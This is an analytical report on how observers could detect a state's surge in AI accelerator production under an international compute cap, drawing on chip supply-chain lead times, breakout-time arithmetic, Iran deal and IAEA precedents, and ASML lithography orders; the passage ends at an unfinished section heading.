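# Observable commercial signs of an imminent surge in AI accelerator production

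## How AI accelerators are made and what a production surge would mean

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, which include the H100. AI computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, attributes over 60% of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia's designs and much of the rest to Google's and Amazon's. The total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling roughly every seven months.

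Governments that wanted to jointly restrain AI would probably start with this hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the reasons: outsiders can detect large clusters, sellers can withhold hardware from a buyer, inspectors can measure its capacity, and very few firms make it. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy.

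A state under an international cap on computing power could break the cap, or prepare to leave it, through a production surge, which means making a large number of new accelerators. Someone would usually have to order machines, construct buildings, sign memory contracts or hire engineers first, which would leave commercial traces. Whether these traces would warn other states in time depends partly on breakout time (the time between deciding to break an agreement and having the prohibited capability) and partly on how accelerators are manufactured.

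### From wafer to data centre

An AI accelerator is a small assembly of chips sold as one product. SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints* describes the H100 as an 814-square-millimetre processor surrounded by six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the most common version, one of the six is a dummy that only provides structural support. The processor and stacks rest on a thin slice of silicon called the interposer, which rests on a substrate, the layered board that connects the package to the server.

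The processor starts as a blank silicon wafer in a fab, or chip factory. Lithography machines print circuit patterns on the wafer layer by layer, while other machines deposit and etch material between printings. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines print the coarser layers. One finished wafer yields dozens of usable processors.

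An accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from different factories than its processor. HBM makers stack memory chips on top of a base chip. *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron's diverging approach to HBM4 base dies* (Wang, 2026) reports that the three producers have chosen different ways of making that base for the newest generation. HBM takes about three times as much silicon as DDR5, the ordinary memory of servers and PCs, for the same amount of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026). A memory maker that moved wafers from DDR5 to HBM would therefore get about a third as much memory from them.

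Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion* describes TSMC's method, CoWoS. The packager first makes an interposer, which holds wiring but no transistors, then mounts the processor and memory on it and attaches the whole assembly to a substrate. A packaging failure can ruin the processor and memory along with the package. Testing takes place before and after packaging, and it has become slower. The chief executive of Advantest, which makes test machines, said that Nvidia's Blackwell generation takes three to four times as long to test as the H100's generation because each unit goes through dozens of tests on different tools (Tom's Hardware, *Blackwell GPU reportedly takes 3X to 4X longer to test than Hopper*).

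Then contract manufacturers build the servers. Even at this stage, an obscure part could hold up a surge. In Nvidia's *How the World's Most Advanced AI Infrastructure Supply Chain Invents the Future* (2026), the company's head of operations, Deb Shoquist, describes a cartridge of 1,500 small cables for which the supplier, Amphenol, built over a hundred automated lines.

Epoch AI has estimated most of the step times by working back from the sale of the finished accelerator. With the firms that dominate each step, they look like this:

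| Step | Time | Main firms |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer processing | About three months in the fab; the finished wafer leaves about 10 weeks before the accelerator's sale | TSMC, with about 90% of world capacity at the finest processes |
| HBM production | Stacks must be ready about 8 weeks before sale | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Wafer test and dicing | 1–4 weeks | TSMC, King Yuan Electronics (KYEC) |
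| Packaging, final assembly and test | About 8 weeks | TSMC, SPIL, Amkor; for substrates Ibiden, Unimicron, Kinsus, Samsung Electro-Mechanics |
| Server assembly | Comes on top of Epoch AI's figures | Foxconn, Wistron |
| Installation in a data centre | Four to five months | Data-centre owners and their contractors |

These numbers are rough. The three months in the fab are an industry rule of thumb. The 10 weeks are a modelling assumption with a range of 8 to 14, and Epoch AI used 16 weeks in a companion analysis. The installation time comes from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who wants to cut it to one month (Wallstreetcn's *黄仁勋算了一笔账*, a Chinese news item of October 2026). The current installation time fits the 150 days Epoch AI assumes between when a data centre's roof is completed and when it starts operating.

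In total, a blank wafer takes a little over five months to become an accelerator ready for sale, and close to ten months to become one in use. If Huang achieves his goal, the second figure will drop to six or seven months. These figures assume that every machine needed is already installed.

### What a cap would restrict

No international cap on computing power is in force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft of one, written as a treaty with the United States and China leading a coalition. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

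The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It also requires owners to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, in a declared facility open to inspectors.

These thresholds are low enough that a cheat could cross them without a production surge, and so without the warning signs a surge would give. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, at half their theoretical speed, would take two years to reach 10^24 operations. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 H100s that nobody had counted would take 12 days. A surge makes sense for a state that wants to train at the frontier or beyond it, with hundreds of thousands of accelerators or more.

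Under Article VI of the draft, a technical body would monitor the making of HBM and processors, then testing, packaging and assembly, and would track every new accelerator until it was in a declared facility. Production would stop wherever monitoring proved impossible. Scher and colleagues leave the methods to an annex, but the obvious ones are cameras on the production lines, inspections and counts. Counting is probably the most useful. An inspector who knows how many processors left the fab, how many HBM stacks arrived and how many finished packages came out can check that the numbers match, provided defective parts are also counted. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a loose precedent. It let inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants and weigh, or sometimes x-ray, the larger vehicles that left.

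The draft is stricter about the equipment for making accelerators than about accelerators themselves. Sales of accelerators between members would have a presumption of approval. Any sale of the equipment, even within one country, would need the consensus of the Executive Council, which at first means the United States and China. Scher and colleagues reason that an accelerator lasts only a few years, whereas a factory keeps producing more. They also worry that a country could join, build up a supply chain and then leave.

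The last paragraph of Article VI of the draft says the Council "may impose limits on total annual production". This is the closest the draft comes to capping output, and it looks weak. The Council makes such decisions by consensus, so either of its two founding members could block a limit on itself. That member could then run its existing production lines at full capacity and put every accelerator in a declared, monitored building. Inspectors would count the accelerators correctly, but the member would break no rule until the day it withdrew.

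### Three routes to a surge

A state can raise output by building new fabs, installing new machines in existing buildings, or using its existing machines more fully.

New fabs take years to build but add the most capacity. They also leave the most signs: permits, machine orders, hiring, and land clearing and construction that satellites can photograph.

When a manufacturer installs new machines in an existing building, the outside of the building changes little, and the main signs are orders and deliveries at a small number of equipment makers. This can be much quicker than constructing a new building. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports that makers of packaging equipment were quoting at least seven to nine months between order and delivery in mid-2026. But it can also be slow. Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, agreed in November 2026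 to raise the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia at its Taoyuan campus more than 3.5-fold. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, but the target date for the additional capacity is the third quarter of 2028, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout*.

When chipmakers produce more accelerators on machines they already have, the main signs are shortages for phone and PC makers, who lose their share of a fab's output, and larger orders for substrates and HBM. TSMC regularly shifts capacity between customers. In September 2026 it gave more of its 3-nanometre capacity to Amazon's chip-design unit while supply was tight for everyone (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). Extra output does not usually come from idle machines at present. Nvidia has indicated that world production could fall short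 of its customers' demand by about $100 billion next year (Martin, 2026, *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*), so a surge by this route would mostly mean taking capacity from other chip buyers.

Epoch AI found that the four largest accelerator designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor wafers in 2025, but over 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity and of HBM by value. If all capacity had gone to accelerators, the fabs could have made around eight times as many accelerator processors, but the packaging lines and memory makers could have handled only perhaps a tenth more. Diverting capacity from other products would therefore have left most of the extra processors without packaging or memory. A real surge would combine fuller use of the fabs with new machines for packaging and memory, which makes packaging and memory the more useful things to watch.

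A production cap could leave idle capacity that a state could later use for a surge. CoWoS capacity grew from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects around 100,000 at the end of 2026. If a treaty held production to a quarter of capacity but left the machines in place, the host state could quadruple its output in about five months, the time a wafer takes to pass through the production chain, without ordering new machines or constructing new buildings. The more the cap reduced production, the more idle capacity there would be, unless the treaty also required machines to be removed. Scher and colleagues provide for oversight when a factory closes or changes its purpose, but not for removing spare machines from a factory that stays open.

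A state might also skip production and use a stockpile of finished accelerators that it already holds outside monitoring. This would produce none of the signs above, because the orders and construction happened in the past. Observers could still look for the data centre, its electricity use and the people who run it. Large stocks can build up for innocent reasons. Nvidia held about 700,000 H200 accelerators at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites, probably for Chinese customers who were waiting for export approval. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed, so that stock equalled about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

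A stockpile of components removes some production steps but not others. Nvidia reported $3.8 billion of raw materials in its January 2026 accounts, and Epoch AI assumes that the part meant for data-centre GPUs is mostly high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A state with a stockpile of HBM would still have to make processors and package them, but it would not need to place a new order that memory makers could notice.

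### Who can see what

Equipment suppliers are the first to learn of an expansion, because the customer asks them for quotations months before anything reaches a factory. But they may not tell anyone. *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC put the suppliers of its next packaging technology under a gag order in 2026, which was ordinary commercial secrecy. A government preparing to break a treaty could legally require the same silence, at least from firms on its own territory.

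Treaty inspectors would have the best view of declared factories and data centres. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give them an updated register of every large cluster at least every 90 days, and 14 days' notice before any accelerators were moved. They would learn little about undeclared factories from their cameras and counts.

Only governments can combine secret and commercial evidence. They have satellites, intercepted communications and cyber operations, which arms-control treaties group together as "national technical means", and they hold customs and export-licence records that no private observer can demand. However, they may not want to show other states how they got their evidence.

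Market analysts work from company accounts, supplier rumours and site visits, and their estimates can be good. SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, and Epoch AI each estimated how many 3-nanometre wafers TSMC shipped in each quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI's figures were between 4% and 13% higher. But Epoch AI's method starts from the revenue that TSMC discloses for each process, and a state-owned manufacturer could stop publishing such figures.

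Open-source researchers, who use only public material, cover much of the same ground and publish what they find. Epoch AI dates the start of data-centre construction from satellite images and local permits, and keeps open databases of accelerator sales and imports built on financial reports and customs data. Satellite images can show construction soon after it starts, but sales and component figures come later because they depend on company reports. Epoch AI's estimates for the last quarter of 2025, for example, draw on results that the chip designer AMD published only after the first quarter of 2026 had ended. A delay of that length matters little if a surge requires a new fab, but it uses up most of the five months in which idle lines could turn wafers into accelerators.

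## What counts as warning time

Warning time is the breakout time left after observers have seen a sign and accepted what it means. If a sign of a surge appears two years ahead and other governments doubt it for 23 months, they get one month of warning. Proctor (2024), in a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, lists timeliness as one of seven principles of warning, meaning that decision-makers need enough time to reach a decision and carry it out.

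In months, warning time is

W = L + Q/r − D

where:

- L is the lead time to first output, starting on the day the state decides on a surge
- Q is the number of accelerators that matters, for example enough to train a model the treaty forbids
- r is the number the state makes each month once output has started
- D is the delay, starting on the same day, until observers see a sign and accept it

The first two terms, L + Q/r, make up the breakout time. The state waits L months for its first accelerators and then another Q/r months to accumulate enough of them.

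The numbers in this example are illustrative. A state needs 300,000 accelerators, can make 50,000 a month, and must wait 12 months for the first ones, so its breakout time is 12 + 6 = 18 months. Two months pass before it places its first large order, three more before news of the order reaches observers, and another three before their governments agree on what it means. D is therefore 8 months, and W is 10. If the governments took 14 months to agree instead of three, W would be −1, and the state would have all its accelerators a month before they agreed that it was cheating.

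The formula leaves out some factors that affect breakout time. Output rarely jumps straight to its full rate, and a steady four-month climb to that rate would add two months. A state that already held 150,000 accelerators would need only 150,000 more, which would take three months off. If breakout requires a running cluster, installing the last batch also adds time.

### The longest missing step sets the lead time

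A state can start a building, order machines and sign memory contracts in the same week. When steps run in parallel like this, the state only has to wait for the slowest. Their durations add up only when one step must follow another, as when engineers need a building's floor in place before they can install machines.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a fab building takes 20 months before it is ready for machines. The machines take 14 months to arrive and six to install, and a packaging line takes 10 months to set up. The first wafers then take five months to become accelerators, with the last two months spent in packaging. These times add up to 55 months, but the true lead time is much shorter and depends on what the state already has.

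| What the state still lacks | Longest path (months) | L | W, if Q/r = 6 and D = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, machines and packaging line | 20 + 6 + 5 | 31 | 29 |
| Machines and packaging line | 14 + 6 + 5 | 25 | 23 |
| Packaging line | 10 + 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The packaging line sets the lead time only in the third row, where the fab can process wafers while engineers are still installing the line. In the first two rows, halving the time for the packaging line would not shorten the lead time. Observers therefore learn most about the time remaining from the longest step that a state has not yet finished.

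The table also shows how much idle capacity is worth to a cheat. If a state finished the long steps lawfully and decided on a surge only afterwards, its neighbours' warning time would fall from 29 months to three. (D would not really be the same in every row, since a building is easier to spot than a memory contract. Later sections give real lead times for each step.)

### The one-year target in the Iran deal

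The best-known diplomatic use of breakout time was in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* defined breakout time as the time Iran would need to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon. It estimated that time at two to three months before the deal and said the deal would extend it to at least a year for at least ten years.

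The negotiators reached that goal mainly by lowering r. Iran would cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104, and only 5,060 of those would enrich uranium. It would also reduce its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg, because partly enriched uranium needs less further enrichment. L hardly mattered, since the centrifuges were already spinning. Iran was more like a state with idle chip production lines than one that still has to build a fab.

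The one-year figure followed from the deal's limits on centrifuges and uranium, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2024). The deal's text contains no one-year rule. The same paper illustrates the longest-step rule. US intelligence thought Iran would need a year for the rest of the work on a weapon, but Iran could do that work while it enriched uranium, so the total was about one year, not two.

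The Congressional Research Service quotes Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under Obama, as saying that the year was meant to give enough time "to generate an international response". In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015), Olli Heinonen, former chief inspector of the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), split breakout time into detection time and action time. His action time is W in the formula above.

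Heinonen doubted that a year would be enough, or that the deal would provide one. For terms close to the final ones, he calculated a breakout time of seven to nine months. If Iran cheated openly, he expected inspectors to notice within two weeks and the IAEA's board to need another week or two. If Iran cheated secretly, laboratory analysis of samples would take at least two months, and a second round at least another month. That would leave three or four months to act.

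Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb*, a repost of a 2015 Washington Post article by Heinonen, Michael Hayden and Ray Takeyh, is even more pessimistic. US agencies might take months to validate a report of cheating. The IAEA might then spend months arguing with Iran about access, and the Security Council would need at least a few more months to agree on a response. On these estimates, D alone could use up most of the year. The article argued against the deal as it then stood, so it may overstate the delays, but none of the steps looks far-fetched, and a treaty on accelerators would need similar ones.

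The deal seems to have achieved its target while it lasted. The Arms Control Association (2021) quotes a January 2019 US intelligence assessment that Iran's compliance had extended the breakout time from a few months to about a year. But the United States had left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019. By March 2022, a State Department official put the breakout time at as little as one week. The Congressional Research Service reports that returning to the old limits would not have restored the full year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. Something similar could happen with chips, because a state that dismantled a production line would still have the engineers who had run it.

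The one-year figure also assumed that Iran would use its declared facilities. The US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones, for which the calculation is of little use. The calculation also requires inspectors. After the war that began in February 2026, Iran and the United States were still negotiating a permanent settlement in June, and the head of the IAEA said that any Iranian pledge would need very strong verification (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026). *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, by Stephen N R, reported that inspectors were still locked out. Nobody can put a reliable upper limit on D in such conditions.

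### The IAEA's deadlines for detection

The Iran deal tried to lengthen the breakout time, while the IAEA's routine inspections limit D. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary sets target times for detecting the diversion of nuclear material, based on how quickly the material could be made usable in a bomb. The agency's estimates of how long this would take, which it calls conversion times, are unchanged in the 2022 edition.

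| Material | Time to turn it into bomb components | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | One month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times assume, pessimistically, that the state has already built every facility it needs, tested the process and made the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The IAEA therefore plans for the case in the bottom row of the previous table. Even so, the targets are not strict enough to guarantee any warning. Inspectors could meet the one-month target for plutonium metal and still arrive weeks after the state had finished the components. The glossary allows longer targets for states in which the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared activity.

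A treaty on accelerators could schedule its inspections in a similar way. Finished accelerators would need the most frequent checks, then processors and memory awaiting packaging, then wafers. The 90-day register updates in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would be slow by the IAEA's standard for material that is ready to use.

The IAEA also needs a value for Q. It uses "significant quantities", such as 8 kg of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that these are about eight times too high. If Q for accelerators were too high by the same factor, the state in the first example would need 37,500 accelerators, not 300,000. It would make them in under a month instead of six months, and the warning time would fall from ten months to about five. Q is also harder to settle for accelerators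 than for plutonium, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a given capability requires.

### A proposal for two to three years

A September 2026 proposal applies the Iran deal's method to a pause in AI development. Under the proposal, governments would set limits so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from permitted AI systems to dangerous ones. The target is this delay, rather than a fixed limit on capabilities or hardware. The proposal counts AI systems as dangerous if they can improve themselves without human help or can help people carry out biological weapons attacks.

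The author wants only one year, enough for slow institutions to react, but aims for three because the breakout time is hard to estimate. Enriching the second half of the uranium for a bomb takes about as much work as the first half, and having the first half does not speed up the work. But researchers can use AI models to help develop the next ones, so progress may accelerate as it nears the danger point. If the breakout time turns out to be a third of the estimate, aiming for three years still leaves one, while aiming for one leaves only four months.

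Under the proposal, governments could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or fewer accelerators, and could loosen one limit if they tightened the other. They would tighten the limits if somebody leaked a more efficient training method or released a powerful model.

The margin seems sensible, but the target may be out of reach without drastic steps. The author thinks AI is only one to two years from full self-improvement at the current pace, and so suggests destroying the weights (the learned parameters) of some of the strongest existing models. A government unwilling to do that would have to compensate by restricting hardware. It would need early signs of a production surge more if it had less time.

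### How much a sign should change an observer's mind

Signs differ in how early they appear, how visible they are, and how strongly they indicate a surge rather than ordinary business. Few are early, visible and strong evidence all at once. A request for a quotation comes early, but only the supplier sees it. Anyone with satellite images can see a new fab, but most new fabs are ordinary business. A gap in an inspector's count of finished packages would be strong evidence of cheating, but it appears only once the accelerators exist.

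Bayes' rule shows how much a sign should change an observer's estimate. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 2% chance that a state is preparing a surge. Out of 1,000 such cases, 20 are surges and 980 are not. Suppose also that a sign such as a very large packaging order appears in 90% of surges and 9% of the other cases, which makes it ten times as likely in a surge. It will then appear in 18 of the 20 surges and in about 88 of the 980 other cases. When the observer sees the sign, the chance of a surge rises to 18 in 106, or about 17%, so ordinary business is still about five times as likely.

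The calculation is quicker with odds. The initial odds are 1 to 49, and the sign multiplies them by ten, giving 10 to 49, or a probability of 17%. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises the odds to 100 to 49, or about 67%.

For comparison, when the IAEA uses statistical tests to look for missing material, it usually accepts at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, and its "high" standard is a 90% chance of detection. At those rates, an alarm is 18 times as likely when material is missing as when none is, but it would still raise a 2% probability that material is missing to only about 27%.

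The absence of a sign is also evidence. If the packaging order in the example did not appear, the chance of a surge would fall from 2% to about 0.2%, but only if the state could not have hidden the order.

### Why signs from the same boom are not independent

The 67% depends heavily on the assumption that the orders are independent, meaning that in ordinary business a large packaging order does not make a large memory order more likely. Real orders badly violate this assumption because a boom in AI spending produces both.

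Suppose a boom occurs in one of every ten ordinary cases. Each of the two orders has a 90% chance of appearing during a boom, and neither ever appears without a boom or a surge. Each order then appears in 9% of ordinary cases, as before, and is still ten times as likely under a surge. The two appear together in 8.1% of ordinary cases and 81% of surges, so the pair is also only ten times as likely under a surge. The second order adds no information because the packaging order already shows that there is either a surge or a boom, and the memory order is equally likely in both. The probability of a surge therefore stays at 17%.

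The signs are less informative if the observer already knows that a boom is under way, as in 2026. Even the first order is then 90% likely whether or not there is a surge, so seeing it leaves the probability of a surge at 2%.

These numbers describe an extreme case. If the memory order were twice as likely under a surge as in a boom, the two signs together would give about 29%, which is still informative but far below 67%.

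If a treaty effectively capped the number of accelerators anyone could sell, these signs might be stronger evidence than they are today, because a boom in AI spending would no longer be a good explanation for a new packaging line. A boom in phones, PCs or cars would still produce some of the same signs, since their makers also buy chips and memory.

This matters for proposals to combine many signs in one monitoring system. One informal proposal, modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering systems, would link company registrations, customs records, building permits, grid connections, job adverts, satellite images and water use. It is meant to find hidden data centres and training runs, but the same approach would suit factories. It could reveal what no single record shows, such as one buyer splitting an order among several shell companies.

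A warning system could produce false certainty if it treated signs driven by the same market boom as independent evidence. Five such signs, each ten times more likely with a surge than without one, would raise an estimated 2% chance of a surge to more than 99.9%. A better system would first estimate what the market would have ordered anyway and count only the excess. That estimate would probably be the hardest part to build.

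### Why visible signs go unbelieved

Governments would not necessarily accept a sign quickly even if the arithmetic behind it were perfect. In *Warning Intelligence* (1987), Cynthia Grabo drew on her 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense. She thought that most warning failures came from misperception and faulty analysis, and that lack of information was rarely the main cause. She also thought that a warning is useless until it has convinced the person who must act on it.

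*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* adds an organisational reason for failure. Information passes through many people with different roles before it reaches someone with the authority to decide, and any of them can misread it.

Grabo found that people readily accept evidence that fits what they already believe, and may need a large amount of unambiguous evidence before they consider an alternative. Analysts who have put a view in print are especially reluctant to change it. An analyst who has spent three years attributing every new packaging line to the AI boom will probably attribute the next one to it too. People also tend to assume that foreign leaders think as they do, so they consider it unlikely that a leader will take a step they would find reckless, such as leaving a treaty.

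Repeated false alarms make this worse. Early in the Second World War, Hitler kept postponing his attack on Western Europe. Grabo points out that informants' warnings of each planned attack were correct when given, but that they led to disbelief, and the French and Dutch failed to alert their forces for the real attack on 10 May 1940. In the Bayesian example above, an observer who raised the alarm at every large packaging order would be wrong about five times for each time he was right, and his government would probably stop listening after a few false alarms.

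Apparent agreement between sources can also mislead. Grabo calls it "false confirmation" when the same information arrives by several routes from one origin. This is common in chip news, where a single supplier's rumour can appear in a trade newspaper, an analyst's note and a dozen websites within a day.

Deception can be simple. Armies have described deployments as exercises, and a state could describe a packaging plant as a supplier to phone makers. The state would not have to lie if the plant did serve phone makers for its first year.

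Grabo argued that a massive and sudden military build-up, beyond any defensive need, usually means that a state expects to use force, because such preparations are too costly and disruptive to undertake for nothing. A chip factory, however, can pay for itself, so its cost is much weaker evidence of hostile intent.

Analysts who always assumed the worst would lose their credibility, but governments do not have to wait for certainty before responding. Grabo thought the US Navy would probably have dispersed its fleet if it had seen even a 10% chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor. A response makes sense once the probability of the threat exceeds C/(C + H), where C is the harm done by responding needlessly and H is the harm that a justified response would prevent. If H is 20 times C, as it might be for a request to inspect a factory, the threshold is about 5%, and a single good sign is enough.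 Needless sanctions would do more harm, so sanctions would need stronger evidence.

D therefore depends on the response. In the first example, news of the order arrived five months after the decision. A government that asked for an inspection immediately would have 13 months left. One that waited for its allies to agree would have ten, or four if a body like the Security Council then took another six months.

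## Orders for lithography and other chipmaking machines

A state that lacks chipmaking machines has to order them many months before it can make extra processors, so machine orders could be one of the earliest signs of a production surge. They also go to very few suppliers. ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines and, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), accounts for 90% of shipments of immersion DUV machines. Immersion machines are the most capable DUV machines, and they print finer patterns by keeping a layer of water between the lens and the wafer.

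### From order to first wafers

Toby Sterling of Reuters reported in January 2025 that ASML takes about six to 18 months to fill an order. EUV machines are toward the longer end of that range, and the queue has grown since. Futurum's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings* reports that most orders from the last quarter of 2025 were for delivery in 2027, a wait of 12 to 27 months.

Building and testing a machine takes up only part of this wait. According to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*, ASML recently needed about 22 weeks to build and test an EUV machine and was trying to cut that to 15 or 16, partly by testing less. The rest of the wait is for parts and for a place in the queue. Faster assembly would directly save a customer less than two months. But ASML could then build about 40% more machines in the same clean rooms, if the parts arrived in time, and that would shorten the queue.

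Customers can cause delays too. Futurum links the late timing of ASML's 2026 deliveries partly to customers whose clean rooms were not yet ready.

After delivery, engineers install the machine and qualify it by printing test wafers until the layers line up and few enough chips are defective. By rough estimate, this might take three to six months for an EUV machine and one to three for a DUV machine in a fab that already runs the same model. New models take longer. *Shipment of ASML's high-NA tools to start "within a few months"* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that a new type of machine typically needs 12 to 18 months after the first production shipments to prove itself. High-NA machines are the newest type of EUV machine and print finer patterns than earlier ones. A state whose engineers had never run an EUV machine would probably also take longer.

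| Stage | EUV machine | Immersion DUV machine |
|---|---|---|
| Order to shipment | 12–27 months | 6–18 months |
| Installation and qualification | 3–6 months | 1–3 months |
| First wafers to finished accelerators | 5 months | 5 months |
| Total | 20–38 months | 12–26 months |

The DUV delivery times date from before the current shortage, so they may now be too short.

Lithography machines cannot make chips alone. According to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, chipmaking takes hundreds of process steps on dozens of kinds of machine, which together make up 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab. Most of the etching, deposition and inspection tools come from four firms: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Delivery times for these tools are usually shorter than for EUV machines.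 A reasonable guess for late 2026 is six to twelve months, roughly the same as for packaging equipment.

A buyer can therefore order these tools well after the EUV machines and still have everything arrive together. An EUV order alone may only reserve a place in the queue. Orders for etching and inspection tools for the same site come later but are much better evidence of imminent production, because a buyer who has placed both kinds of order probably means to start within a year or so.

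### How many accelerators one machine supports

ASML's current EUV machine can process 230 wafers an hour, its finance chief Roger Dassen says in the *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Each wafer has to go through the machine once for every layer that EUV prints. A rough estimate of yearly output goes like this:

- At full speed, day and night, the machine would make about 2 million exposures a year (230 × 8,760 hours). Assume that maintenance, breakdowns and slower exposures halve this to 1 million.
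- Assume that a wafer of recent accelerator processors needs 20 EUV exposures. The machine then supports 50,000 wafers a year.
- A wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of the H100's. Assume that 40 of them work. That makes 2 million processors a year.

Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators each contain two processors of about this size, so the machine would support about 1 million accelerators. The three assumptions are guesses, so the result could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. It also leaves out memory, for which chipmakers use some EUV.

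Even so, a single EUV machine could print the processors for the 300,000 accelerators in the earlier example in under two months, if each accelerator had one processor. A country that already has a large advanced fab could find that much capacity by printing fewer phone chips, so it would have no reason to order another machine. An EUV order is a more useful sign for a state that has few or no EUV machines.

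DUV machines support far fewer. Fedasiuk and Torres put the theoretical ceiling for one immersion machine at 2.4 million exposures a year. They also say that a 7-nanometre processor takes more than 80 lithography steps, about a dozen of which need two to four exposures each without EUV, so about 100 exposures a wafer is a reasonable upper estimate. For the 5-nanometre process of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, the low end of their range is that 20% of processors work. At that yield, a machine running at half its ceiling would support about 150,000 processors a year. A surge of 300,000 accelerators would need two such machines for a year, or a dozen for two months.

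Chipmakers can also add capacity by upgrading machines they already have. ASML's sales of service and upgrades reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, €400 million more than it had forecast. Dassen attributed the excess mainly to upgrades, and said customers like them because they add capacity quickly inside an existing fab. ASML's next EUV model will process 260 wafers an hour, 13% more than the current one. If an upgrade gave a similar gain, upgrading eight machines would add about as much output as buying a new one, and an observer who counted only new machines would miss the increase.

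### What a full order book does to the sign

ASML expects to ship about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, up from its April target of at least 60. It sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, four of them high-NA, and 44 in 2024, according to ASML's *Financial performance*. When it raised the 2026 target in July, ASML also planned 30% more for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, with the same increases for its roughly 130 immersion DUV machines. That would mean about 85 EUV and 170 immersion machines in 2027, and about 110 EUV and 220 immersion machines in 2028.

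By October even this looked too small. Ingham (2026), in *Europe's most valuable company says it cannot build chip kit fast enough*, quotes ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, as expecting that planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers". Some customers were interested in placing orders for 2029 and even 2030. According to MarketWatch's *Chip bellwether ASML says customers are already asking to place orders* (2026), a Citigroup analyst thought this interest mattered more than whether ASML could get close to 90 EUV machines in 2027. ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September, as Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports, but the campus will probably not add much output before 2028.

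A newcomer would struggle to get EUV machines quickly. TNW reported in July that ASML was close to fully booked for 2027. A state that placed its first order in December 2026 would probably wait until at least January 2028 for the machine, and until about September 2028 for the first accelerators. If other governments learned of the order quickly, they would have most of that time to respond.

Established customers such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel, by contrast, already have machines on the way. A government with power over one of these firms could decide on a surge in 2027 and use machines the firm had ordered in 2025 for ordinary commercial reasons. The order would predate the decision, so it would not be evidence of a planned surge.

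A full order book also hides unusual orders. An EUV machine costs about $200 million, or €180 million, so ten would cost €1.8 billion. ASML (2026) reported that its new orders (bookings) rose from €5.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to €13.2 billion in the fourth. The increase alone would have paid for more than 40 EUV machines. Analysts had expected fourth-quarter orders of €6.85 billion on average, according to Bloomberg's *ASML Investors Press Executives on Outlook Despite Bookings Beat* (2026). Analysts who underestimated one quarter's orders by the price of 35 machines would not notice ten extra ones. Ten machines would also have been only 7% of ASML's unfilled EUV orders at the end of 2025, which totaled €25.5 billion according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

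### Who can see an order

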